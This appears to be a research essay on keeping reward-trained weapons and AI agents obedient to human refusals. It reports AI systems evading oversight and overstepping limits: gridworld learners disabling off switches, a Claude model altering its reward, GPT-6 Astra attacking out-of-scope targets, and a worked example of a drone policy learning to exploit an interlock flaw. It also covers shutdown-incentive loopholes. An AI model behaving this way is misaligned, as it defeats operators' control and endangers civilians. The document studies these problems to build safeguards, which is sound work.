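U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

where U_N is the ordinary score for the task, U_S is a score for shutting down properly, and f(a) is the compensation:

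f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term gives the system the score it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down, so it gains nothing by causing a press. Soares and colleagues proved that such a system shuts down when told to and will not give up any of its ordinary score to change the chance of being told.

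The compensation has to be the right size. They showed that with too little, a system may give up some reward to keep people from pressing the button, and with too much, it may give up some reward to get the button pressed. A flat 10 points for every refusal is too much for some of the drone's targets, because the drone could propose ten empty barns, wait for ten refusals and collect 100 points. The compensation for a barn should be what destroying it would have earned, which is nothing. So the designers need a reliable estimate of what each refused strike would have earned.

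Soares and colleagues also identified two gaps that remain even when compensation is perfect. The system will not give up anything to keep the shutdown mechanism working. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it also won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command. Similarly, the drone would not give up a point to repair its receiver. If the valley where the operator's signal fails scored a single point more than the ridge, the drone would take the valley. Carey found the same weakness in a simple version of the method, where the result depended entirely on whether avoiding the off switch brought a trivial loss or a trivial gain.

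The other gap is that, before the button is pressed, the system acts as though nobody will press it. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But suppose the system first builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Every toss without a press is then heads and pays 10, and the system is compensated at the same rate for tosses with a press, so the plan is worth 10. The drone could do the equivalent by provoking a refusal whenever the mission is going badly, perhaps by swerving towards a village once the radar has driven off. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but they saw no easy fix for the system's neglect of the shutdown mechanism.

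### From shutdown to a single refusal

Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for a solution. The system should shut down when people press a shutdown button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise do its job. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved that it is difficult for any agent that satisfies some ordinary-looking conditions to have neither incentive. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and it will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

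Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews the six conditions. Five are fairly standard, such as the requirement that the agent's preferences not be circular. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about whether it has tampered. Thorstad doesn't challenge the first five, but asks whether agents have to meet the sixth. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it finds on the pavement but still drops it when asked.

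The example of the dog is a fair reply to the claim that a preference for striking must defeat a refusal. Training can produce a drone that strikes after a "yes" and holds after a "no". But Thornley's theorem is about what happens before the request, and many dogs that drop things when asked will also run away so that nobody can ask. A designer can reject the sixth condition by training the drone to treat tampering as bad in itself, but this brings back the problem of listing every kind of tampering.

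Thornley proposes removing the preference by having agents compare only histories of the same length. *Corrigibility Transformation* explains that such agents therefore do not make sacrifices to lengthen a history by avoiding shutdown. The paper objects that the method can reduce performance and that it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed.

Weapons pose a further difficulty because a refused strike does not end the mission. A mission can last just as long whether the operator approves or refuses a strike on the radar. An agent that compares missions of equal length would therefore prefer the one in which it destroys the radar. The method might help a weapon accept an order to come home, but it doesn't obviously help it accept an order to leave one vehicle alone.

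Thorstad also argues that solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance, and that justifying this loss requires more evidence about how far systems resist shutdown. He is writing about the risk of human extinction. Someone buying armed drones needs much less evidence to justify the loss, since a single strike on a refused target could kill a family, but the buyer will still notice the drop in performance.

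### Ranking obedience above points

More recent work gives up on putting everything into one score. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to prove that no single stream of points, whose discounted total a system maximises, can meet all five requirements across a broad class of decision problems. These include problems in which the system can switch itself off, rewire things or act catastrophically. The proof suggests that nobody will find a formula that designers can apply to every weapon without looking at the details, though it does not rule out a reward that works for one drone in one particular setting.

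The proposed alternative keeps several scores and ranks them. The system first rules out actions that do worse on the safety scores, then uses the task score only to choose among the rest. No number of radars could then outweigh a refusal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a similar approach, using non-Archimedean utilities, which are values so far apart that no amount of the lower one adds up to the higher. In its version of the shutdown problem, the human sends an instruction along with her preferences, and the system's preferences about the task and about shutdown must not depend on each other.

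A strict ranking matches a prohibition better than a limit on an average does, but it lets tiny differences in risk decide everything. Every flight carries some chance that the drone will miss a refusal because of a weak signal. If one plan has a 0.001 per cent chance of this and another has 0.002 per cent, the system must choose the first, whatever else it involves, and the safest plan is to stay on the ground. Designers could tell the system to treat nearly equal risks as equal, but then they must again decide how many missed refusals to tolerate. The safety score must also measure more than launches after a refusal, because otherwise the drone can score well by preventing refusals from reaching it.

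*Corrigibility Transformation* claims that any goal can be changed so that a system has reason to accept shutdown, without preventing or causing it, and otherwise to pursue its task. The paper also claims that an extension covers any new agents the system builds. If that is right, the method removes the off-switch game's requirement that the system already serve human interests. But the method changes the goal that designers specify, and a trained network may not have acquired that goal, as Turner argued about reward.

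That gap between the designers' goal and the trained network could also work in the operator's favour. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a tendency to accept correction may be self-reinforcing. On this view, training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could give the drone a stable habit of deferring, even if a cleverer policy would score higher. The theorems about best-scoring behaviour would then describe a policy that training never reaches. *The Veto Variable*, which leans towards pessimism, presents its remaining claim as a conjecture and concedes that no existing result settles which view is right.

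## How have reward-trained systems behaved under human limits?

In published flight tests, reward-trained aircraft have mostly stayed within the limits people set, although a pilot or a separate device was usually in place to enforce them. General-purpose software agents, which have many more ways to act, have a worse record. Neither set of evidence seems to include the case most relevant to the commander and her drone, in which a learned system finds a real target and a person refuses its request to strike.

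### Where armed forces use reward training

Most autonomous functions now used in combat appear to rely on written rules and trained image recognition. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes conventional autonomous weapons as typically rule-based and non-adaptive, but also says that a growing number of fielded weapons include machine learning. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI in Ukraine mainly helps to recognise and track targets and to navigate. The systems there typically do not find, select and engage targets by themselves.

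Dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone. Its onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres of the flight, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company behind it, told NPR that the software uses simple image-recognition tools and is very different from the AI in data centres or even in self-driving cars. Nothing in his account suggests training on reward. But arms makers have good reasons to say little about their methods, so a reward-trained steering program could be in service without outsiders knowing.

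An operator can lose the power to refuse a strike regardless of how the weapon was trained. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, describes a strike in November 2025 in which a Ukrainian drone lost its link and its guidance software finished the attack on a Russian tank that a human had selected. The operator could not have called off the attack after the link failed. She also reports that late-2025 versions of the V2U, a Russian drone that selects targets by computer vision, carried no external communications hardware.

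The United States plans to buy about 1,000 uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. FLYING (2026), an aviation magazine, reports that one of the two candidate aircraft has flown semi-autonomously with crewed fighters this year and that the other has begun weapons tests with inert missiles. Tests with live munitions should come later.

As far as is publicly known, researchers have come closer than armies to building a reward-trained weapon. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small aircraft that learned in simulation to fly into other aircraft. Its first real flights went badly, and either the controller or the perception system could have been at fault. The researchers then flew it against virtual targets, six times against a stationary one and eight times against a moving one, and it flew much as it had in simulation. None of these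 tests included an order to break off. The results do make it more plausible that habits learned in simulation will carry over to a real aircraft, which would include a habit of ignoring a human's refusal to authorise an attack.

### What the 2020 dogfights rewarded

Reward training has a longer public record in air combat. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which programs from eight companies flew simulated F-16s. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

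Heron's program flew straight at its opponents while firing and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, pointed out that human pilots in training are normally forbidden to fly head-on at each other or come within 500 feet.

The contest's scoring probably explains some of this. A plane did damage when its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose. The damage per second was

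D = (3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance in feet. A plane did 0.2 units of damage per second from 2,500 feet and 0.8 from 1,000 feet, so closing in quadrupled the score. Nothing in the formula stood for the 500-foot training rule. Heron's program therefore didn't defy a human limit so much as compete under a score that left one out.

Pope, Ide and colleagues at Lockheed Martin built the program that came second in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, and described its rewards in detail in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). The program had three learned policies for flying and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. One flying policy earned points for getting behind its opponent and lost points for coming too close. The other two had rewards that did not depend on the direction of attack, and they learned to attack from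 all sides, including head-on.

All four policies had a penalty for flying too low, because a plane that dropped below 1,000 feet lost the match. At a height of h feet, the penalty at each step was

4 × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 1300)/20))]

The penalty was about 0.03 points at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 and nearly 4 at 1,200, so the program began to lose points well before it reached the real floor. This margin is sensible, and a weapon's designers could put a similar one around a forbidden area.

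The altitude floor was still hard to teach. Each flying policy had learned to avoid it, but the policy that chose between them needed the penalty too, because otherwise it could learn to switch between them in ways that took the plane too low. A drone that combined a searching policy with an attacking policy could have the same problem, even if each had learned to respect refusals. Some opponents could also force a program below the floor. Pope and colleagues took this as a sign that the program needed better low-altitude tactics, so keeping to a limit is partly a matter of skill.

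The penalty was also smaller than the largest reward. In the choosing policy's reward, a perfectly aimed shot earned up to 5 points per step, while the maximum penalty was 4. A step with a perfect shot just above the real floor could therefore score about +1, while a step at a safe height without a shot scored zero at best. This doesn't mean that the program dived for shots, since going below 1,000 feet ended the match. But within the margin above that floor, a good enough shot could outweigh the penalty. A large enough reward could also outweigh the example drone's fixed penalties.

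Pope and colleagues also found that identical software gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were around a millionth, but the program acted 50 times a second, so they sometimes added up and turned a win into a loss. The designers rounded the numbers to fix this.

### Real jets with pilots aboard

DARPA and the Air Force next let learned programs fly the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16. The programs had trained on reward in billions of simulated fights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation without any rule against overstressing the airframe. The engineers added one before the live flights.

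The team flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, ending with dogfights against a crewed F-16, as Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports. Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could disengage the AI. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that they did not have to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The magazine Aerospace America reports that they did not have to use it on any of the flights.

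Some of the limits were close to the rules for using force. A Pentagon update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) lists engagement zones and clear avenues of fire among the norms the programs had to follow, and the Air Force secretary said the team had complied with American norms for safe and ethical use. Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the test pilot school, was a little more guarded. He told Defense One that trust meant compliance with such norms, and that some of the programs' behaviour had differed from what the testers expected.

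This is evidence of compliance, but the sample is small. Even if the chance of a takeover were 13 per cent per flight, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 21 flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing, so no single version flew all 21 flights.

Besides the pilots, the X-62A has another safeguard, a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation publication. If the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a pilot. Officials have publicised that no pilot took over, but apparently not how often the system tripped. A flight in which no pilot touched the switch could have involved a learned program that never came near a limit or one that repeatedly triggered the trips.

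In *Autonomy for the World*, from the supplier Shield AI, an engineer recounts that on early flights the AI was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. Pilots noticed this because they were in the jet, and they suggested tying the AI's closing speed to its distance from the other jet. Engineers built that constraint into the training, and precision and safety improved at once in later tests. This is a company's account of its own product, but it supports the view that training can instil a limit once somebody notices it is missing.

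In 2025 the German company Helsing tested Centaur, an air-combat program trained by reinforcement learning against copies of itself, on a Swedish Gripen E fighter. Helsing (2025) says Centaur flew the jet and gave fire commands to the pilot, who could take back control at any time. Saab (2025), the Gripen's maker, says the program "cued the pilot to fire". Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) gives a more modest account, in which the first two of three flights went through a simulator and a pilot followed Centaur's commands on the third.

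Whichever account is right, the firing decision stayed with a pilot, so these flights are the closest public test of a reward-trained system under an approval rule. The companies' announcements do not cover what Centaur did after the pilot declined a cue, which would be the useful result. It might have broken off, or kept the aircraft's nose on the target and cued again two seconds later.

Later flights provide more experience with AI in control but little information about overrides. In autumn 2025, in a project called Have Remy, students at the test pilot school flew at least five AI agents that tried to dodge simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that one agent banked right and pushed the nose over, lifting the crew out of their seats, in what its testers described as an attempt to turn left. The crew took control when a run ended or when the agent exceeded the safety parameters.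 The students flew more than 100 test points, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*.

In 2026 an AI agent on the X-62A flew 27 intercepts of a live jet over eight flights, using data from a real sensor (Lockheed Martin, *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*, 2026). DARPA (2026) also announced flights of a more ordinary F-16 with a switch between human and AI control. Both announcements use the term "AI agents" for the AI pilots and do not mention reinforcement learning.

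| Tests | Who or what could take control | Reported takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2022–2023 | Two pilots aboard, and automatic safety trips | None by the pilots; no figure for trips |
| Centaur on the Gripen E, 2025 | A safety pilot | No figure |
| Have Remy on the X-62A, 2025 | Two-person crew, and automatic safety trips | Routine after each run; no figure for exceeded limits |
| X-62A intercepts, 2026 | Not described in the announcement | No figure |
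| Modified F-16, 2026 | A pilot with a switch | No figure |

Even a full set of figures would be better evidence of safe flying than of obedience. When a pilot flips the switch, the program loses the controls, whatever it learned in training. As far as is known, none of these programs had an action that could affect the switch, so none had a chance to learn to prevent its use. That is a good reason to build aircraft this way, but it doesn't show what the same programs would do if they had such an action.

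The limits on an uncrewed aircraft have to work without a pilot aboard to intervene. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, programs trained by machine learning flew an uncrewed jet for three hours under a "multi-layer safety framework". The laboratory listed the framework among the things the flight had proved.

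### From toy worlds to a small drone

The experiments that let a learner interfere with its off switch took place in toy worlds. Langlois and Everitt tried four algorithms in the *AI Safety Gridworlds* test, and two of them disabled the switch. In their other experiment, one algorithm learned in all 100 runs to behave well only in the supervisor's simulation.

The 100 out of 100 result is the most worrying in this early work because it suggests that evasion can become the normal outcome of training when the learning method favours it and it is easy to find. But in these worlds the opportunity was within easy reach and the learners could try it repeatedly without penalty, while the jet programs were set up in roughly the opposite way.

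Some later experimenters have put the limit outside the learner instead of relying on the learner itself. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes an experiment in which a small quadrotor imitated a spacecraft inspecting another. A neural network trained on reward steered the quadrotor, and a separate program, called run time assurance, intervened when the network's commands would have been unsafe. The network had not been trained for safety, but the experiment stayed safe and the network kept to its task as far as possible.

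The test conditions were undemanding. An error of one metre in the simulated spacecraft's position corresponded to 1.5 centimetres in the laboratory, and the limits concerned motion, which a program can calculate. A commander may refuse permission for a reason that the drone's sensors cannot measure, so the outside program would have to receive her answer as well as check the flight path.

### Language models that suggest targets or fly drones

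The Pentagon is also bringing language models into targeting, but much less information about this is public. In June 2026 its chief AI officer announced a network of AI agents that would give commanders faster access to information while keeping human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV. The military has not published what, if anything, Anthropic's models contributed to the choice of targets in its operations against Iran, how often officers rejected their suggestions, or whether rejected targets were suggested again.

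The last of these could matter a good deal. A model that only writes recommendations can't launch anything after an officer refuses, but an hour later it could propose the same lorry as a target, with a more confident description. If its training rewarded approved proposals, it might have learned that tired officers are more likely to approve a proposal when it is repeated.

Researchers have begun to test language models on military decisions, but most of this work does not examine how the models behave under human limits. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) had models choose a series of actions in simulated conflicts and assessed those actions for legal and moral risk. It describes a 2025 experiment by Mavi and colleagues that gave models unlawful targeting orders and treated refusals as a sign of respect for the law. The paper found few other published studies that explicitly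 tested language models against humanitarian law.

In Mavi and colleagues' test, a human orders a strike that the model should refuse. The commander has the reverse problem, since she needs the machine to hold fire when she refuses to authorise a strike. A model could do well at one and badly at the other. A model that has learned to act on its own assessment of the law might be harder to stop when it classifies a strike as lawful and the commander has reasons against it that she hasn't typed in.

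Experiments with language models that fly drones come closer to her problem. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) connects models to a drone's autopilot through a safety layer that can refuse their commands. The missions are civilian. One is to fly a square with 60-metre sides, and another is to find the nearest hospital. A third is to fly 50 kilometres north at a height of 20 metres, presumably to test how the model handles an unreasonable request.

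Three much larger sets of tests for language models and drones already existed. According to the same paper, they score a model's output or its planning inside their own simulators, and none sends a command to real autopilot software through a layer that can refuse it. So most of this research leaves out the informative part, which is whether a model reports a refusal or looks for another way to finish the mission.

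### General-purpose agents in 2026

The clearest failures come from agents that write code and operate computers. Their developers train them partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, so, like the example drone, they have been rewarded for getting things done.

How often reward-trained systems break limits depends heavily on the test. In the Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, a Claude model altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials, or 0.02 per cent. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed an attack on simulated targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked to. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government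 tests* (2026).

These figures measure different acts by different models, so averaging them would not be meaningful. The more capable model had the worse rate in the British test, but two models are too few to show a trend. Even without the safeguards, that model completed no such attack in about 70% of runs.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a run in which the agent cheats. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found in June 2026 that one model's score depended on how METR counted cheating. Testers of the example drone would face the same choice. If it destroyed ten targets and the commander had refused three of them, they could record ten successes; seven successes and three violations; or one failed mission. A buyer could tell that something had gone wrong only from the second or third record.

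In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside AI company. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

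These findings do not apply directly to the drone in the wood. A coding agent can run programs, send messages and inspect the system around it, whereas a flight policy may control only a throttle and fins. An agent in a cyber-security test is also told to attack computers, so attacking the wrong one departs only slightly from its assigned task.

The comparison is much closer for a language-model agent that assigns targets to drones from a command post. It may have had the same kind of training and many of the same tools, and it could receive the commander's refusals as text alongside everything else it reads. The military setting may add stricter permissions and better monitoring, but also more urgency and an enemy trying to mislead the agent.

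For such an agent, the range of measured rates matters as much as any single rate. Suppose commanders refuse 10,000 of its proposals in a year. If it tried to get around refusals as rarely as the Claude model altered its reward, it would make two or three attempts. At the rate in the British test of Astra, it would make about 2,900. Nobody has published figures from which a commander could judge which rate is closer to that of her own agent.

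## Can the firing mechanism be kept out of the learned system's reach?

Engineers can fairly easily keep the firing mechanism out of a learned system's reach on a drone that launches missiles, but this is harder on a drone that is itself the munition. The learned software can send a launch request, but an independent interlock, which the software cannot alter, blocks the launch unless it has received a valid human approval. The commander then depends on whether anything the software does can affect the interlock, rather than on how often the software attempts to bypass her refusals. A wiring diagram does not always show whether such an effect is possible.

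### From request to release

Suppose the drone over the woodland carries two computers. The flight computer runs the learned policy, which steers and picks out targets. The gate computer runs a short, hand-written program and has its own battery, memory and radio receiver. One wire from the flight computer to the gate computer carries only numbered requests to launch.

When the policy selects the radar vehicle, the flight computer sends request 41 to the gate. It sends the commander the same number with a picture and a position. If she approves, her console writes a short message m that names the drone, the request number, the position and the time at which the approval expires. The console then computes a tag

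t = MAC(k, m)

where k is a secret key and MAC, a message authentication code, is a standard function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The gate computer holds the only other copy of k. It computes the tag again from the message it received and compares the two. With a 128-bit tag, a random guess has about 3 chances in 10³⁹ of passing. Altering the position in the message makes the tag wrong, and replaying this morning's approval fails because its request number is out of date.

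This gate follows the approval rule, so jamming can prevent a launch but cannot cause one. A policy that has learned to fly where the signal is weak still cannot launch without approval.

The tag proves only that somebody or something used the commander's key. The Pentagon's 2023 directive defines an operator as a person, as Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original version, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The text therefore doesn't support the suggestion in *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons* (Sheehan, 2025) that the directive's switch from "human" to "operator" may be a step towards letting AI systems do the overseeing. But cryptography cannot enforce the directive's definition. If a language-model agent in the command post can use the key, it can approve its own proposals, and the gate will accept them all. Engineers can make this harder by keeping the key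 in a device that signs only when someone presses a physical button on it.

The gate computer arms the weapon by closing one switch in the launcher's power supply, and the flight computer closes another in the same circuit when it commands a launch. Current flows only if both are closed, so the flight computer cannot launch anything by closing its own switch after a refusal.

The fuze inside the missile has its own locks. The American fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each able on its own to keep the fuze from arming. A different physical condition must unlock each one, and the fuze must sense at least one of these conditions after the launch has begun. For example, the rocket's acceleration might unlock one feature, and the flow of air past the missile might unlock the other. The standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that the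 safety system fails before the arming sequence starts.

These locks protect the people near the launcher. A missile that the drone launches against orders accelerates like any other, so its fuze will arm. But designers of an approval gate can borrow the principle that each lock should depend on different evidence. One switch could require a signed approval, and another could require a reading from a separate navigation receiver showing that the drone is inside the approved area.

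In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks prevent arming until a person enters the right code. Later versions lock up after several wrong codes, and their designers buried the mechanism inside the weapon so that bypassing it would be slow and difficult.

The people who operate a lock may also have reasons to weaken it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlocking codes to all zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Whoever is right, a drone crew that loses strikes to jamming every day would have a similar motive to tape down the approval button.

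### A drone that is its own missile

A one-way attack drone has no launcher to disconnect. Its policy attacks by steering the drone into the target, and the policy needs that same steering control to fly. Engineers can lock the warhead, but they also need a way to stop the dive.

Aircraft engineers use run-time assurance for this kind of problem. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by the computer scientist Lui Sha, explains an early version called the Simplex architecture. A sophisticated controller does most of the flying while a simple, well-understood one stands by. A small decision program switches to the simple controller before the aircraft reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system works similarly and has saved pilots who lost consciousness.

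Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, also describe filters that change the main controller's command as little as possible instead of taking over completely. In simplified form, such a filter solves

minimise (u − u*)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

where u* is the command from the learned system, u is the command that reaches the fins, h is the distance from a limit, and α sets how fast the aircraft may approach the limit. Suppose the limit is a floor 100 metres above the ground and α is 0.5 per second. At 140 metres the drone may descend at up to 20 metres a second, at 110 metres at up to 5, and at 100 metres not at all. The learned policy can command a steep dive as often as it likes, and the drone will still level off at 100 metres.

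A valid approval would remove the height floor only over a small patch of ground around the position in the commander's message. The filter needs its own height and position, but it doesn't have to recognise a radar vehicle. It should get those readings from its own instruments. If the flight computer passes it the altimeter reading, the filter is relying on the software it is meant to restrain.

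This kind of filter can also act on a late refusal, within limits. If the drone is diving at 45 degrees and 40 metres a second, the filter takes half a second to react, and the wings can turn the drone with an acceleration of about twice gravity, then the drone loses 14 metres of height while the filter reacts and another 23 while it pulls out. A refusal that arrives when the drone is below about 37 metres, or less than about 1.3 seconds from impact, is too late to prevent a crash, though making the fuze safe, if that is still possible, might prevent the explosion.

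Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, bring the monitor into training. Designers write a rule in temporal logic, such as

G(release → approved)

where G means "at every moment" and the arrow means "only if". From the rule and a simplified model of the surroundings, a program builds a "shield" that permits only actions from which the system can go on obeying the rule. The shield either offers the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

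When the shield replaces an action the learner has chosen, the designers must decide how to reward the learner. They can penalise the blocked action, which teaches the learner to stop proposing it. Or they can credit the blocked action with the reward the replacement earned, but then the learner may keep proposing the blocked action indefinitely and will need the shield for as long as it operates. The interruptible learners discussed earlier have the same weakness.

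### How far the chances multiply

Suppose the drone's policy wrongly requests release, meaning after a refusal, once in 100 missions. Suppose also that the interlock wrongly lets a request through once in a million times. If the two failures are independent, the chance of a launch against orders is

1/100 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100,000,000

per mission. An air force that flew 100,000 such missions a year could expect one launch against orders in a thousand years.

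Now suppose that some fault affects both computers, and that it opens the interlock in one of every 1,000 wrong requests. In general, with w as the chance of a wrong request, c as the share of wrong requests in which a shared fault opens the gate, and f as the chance that the interlock fails by itself, the chance of a launch against orders is

P = w × [c + (1 − c)f]

which here is about 1 in 100,000. The same air force could now expect one such launch every year.

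| Wrong requests | Shared fault opens the gate in | Interlock fails by itself in | Launches against orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mission in 100 | no cases | 1 case in a million | 1 mission in 100 million |
| 1 mission in 100 | 1 case in 1,000 | 1 case in a million | about 1 mission in 100,000 |
| 1 mission in 100 | 1 case in 1,000 | 1 case in a billion | about 1 mission in 100,000 |
| Every mission | no cases | 1 case in a million | 1 mission in a million |
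| Every mission | 1 case in 1,000 | 1 case in a million | about 1 mission in 1,000 |

Making the interlock a thousand times more reliable barely helps while the shared fault remains. The money would be better spent on a second power supply or finding out what the two computers have in common.

Shared faults can be mundane. Suppose the commander's console writes an expiry time of 14:00, meaning local time in a Ukrainian summer, which is 11:00 in Coordinated Universal Time. Both computers on the drone use the same date library, which interprets the figure as universal time, so her approval lasts three hours longer than she intended. When the flight computer requests a launch on the expired approval during those hours, the gate computer allows it every time. A gate computer with its own date code might have the same bug, but would be less likely to.

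The bottom rows of the table are for a drone that requests a launch after every refusal, as a system trained to ignore overrides might. The interlock still helps a lot for that drone, but it is the only protection left.

Repeated requests raise the chance of an unauthorised launch. A policy that sends 50 requests a second for ten minutes makes 30,000 requests. If the interlock has an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly letting each one through, it will launch the missile on about 3 per cent of such missions. Engineers therefore need to know whether "once in a million" refers to missions or to requests. They can also copy the nuclear locks and have the interlock block all further requests for the rest of the mission after, say, three invalid ones, though a policy that often makes invalid requests would then disarm the drone just when the commander wanted to use it.

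A one-in-a-million chance of failure is a reasonable figure for a mechanical lock, which engineers can shake, heat and drop thousands of times, but it is much harder to justify for software. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, warns that engineers can't estimate a software function's chance of failure the way they would for hardware. It instead grades software by how much control the software has over a hazard and how severe an accident could be, and it requires more analysis for higher grades. When an accident could be catastrophic, the top grade requires analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code. Software can fall one grade lower, where code analysis isn't required, if its dangerous commands need an independent mechanism to complete them.

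One practical reason to keep the gate separate from the learned network is that two engineers can read the gate's short program in an afternoon, whereas nobody can find an error by reading through the network's millions of values.

The same standard prefers eliminating a hazard through design, then reducing the risk through design, then adding safety devices such as interlocks, with warnings and training ranked lower still. By that ranking, a drone whose learned software has no output that can start a launch is safer than one that relies on the gate to block launch commands.

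### How training can undo the separation

The chances of each failing can be multiplied together only if the learned system cannot affect the interlock. Training on reward can push the policy towards behaviour that exploits the interlock's weaknesses, even though the policy has no model of the interlock. An ordinary fault in the flight computer would hit one of those weaknesses only by chance.

Suppose the gate computer restarts when its supply voltage dips, because an engineer left out its separate battery to save weight. Its switch is closed for a fraction of a second during the restart. The voltage dips far enough to cause a restart only when all four fin motors reverse at once, which happens by chance during one launch request in a million. A safety analyst who assumed random failures would record f as one in a million.

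Now suppose the designers train the policy in a detailed simulator that includes the electrical system, and the drone earns 10 points for every destroyed radar. Over 100 million simulated requests, the fin motors reverse together about 100 times. When this happens after the operator has refused, the flight scores 10 points more than it should, and training makes the movements that preceded those points more likely. Eventually the policy may twitch the drone's fins whenever it requests a launch. The interlock hardware is unchanged, but it would then fail after nearly every refusal.

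The designers could have separated the gate from the learned system by giving it its own battery. They could also have changed the incentive by awarding points only for authorised strikes, so that training would not reinforce unauthorised ones. If one measure is slightly flawed, the other may still protect them. If they use neither, the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies, because training has since changed the policy it described.

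The policy could not have learned the trick in a cruder simulator with no electrical system. Crude simulators also fail to teach the policy about real dangers, so this is not enough reason to prefer them. But it would be sensible to leave the gate's inner workings out of the simulator and to simulate the gate only as something that always blocks a launch without approval. A policy that keeps learning during real flights could learn from the real voltage, so its values should be frozen before it flies with a live weapon.

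The public American rules on protecting a weapon's controls don't quite require any of this. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the consequences of an unintended strike or of interference by "unauthorized parties". That phrase refers to enemies and intruders, not the weapon's own learned policy, so an engineer could certify the anti-tamper work without checking whether the flight computer can disturb the gate. A careful reviewer might still raise the question under the directive's broader duty to minimise failures.

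### What a perfect gate would still let through

An interlock allows every strike that a person with the key has approved. If the learned system labels a farm workshop as a radar and the commander believes it, her signature is valid and the missile flies to the workshop. The interlock can detect a mismatch between the position she approved and the position loaded into the missile. It cannot check what is at that position unless engineers add a camera and a classifier, and then it is no longer a short program that two people can read in an afternoon.

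NDTV mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. NDTV does not attribute the strike to AI. But if an authorised officer approved it, no interlock of this kind would have stopped it.

The drone can also do harm by crashing, even if it never fires its missile. A drone that weighs 10 kilograms and flies at 40 metres a second carries 8,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than twice that of a typical military rifle bullet. A larger drone could bring down a roof. The height filter reduces this risk, provided it stays on while the drone flies home.

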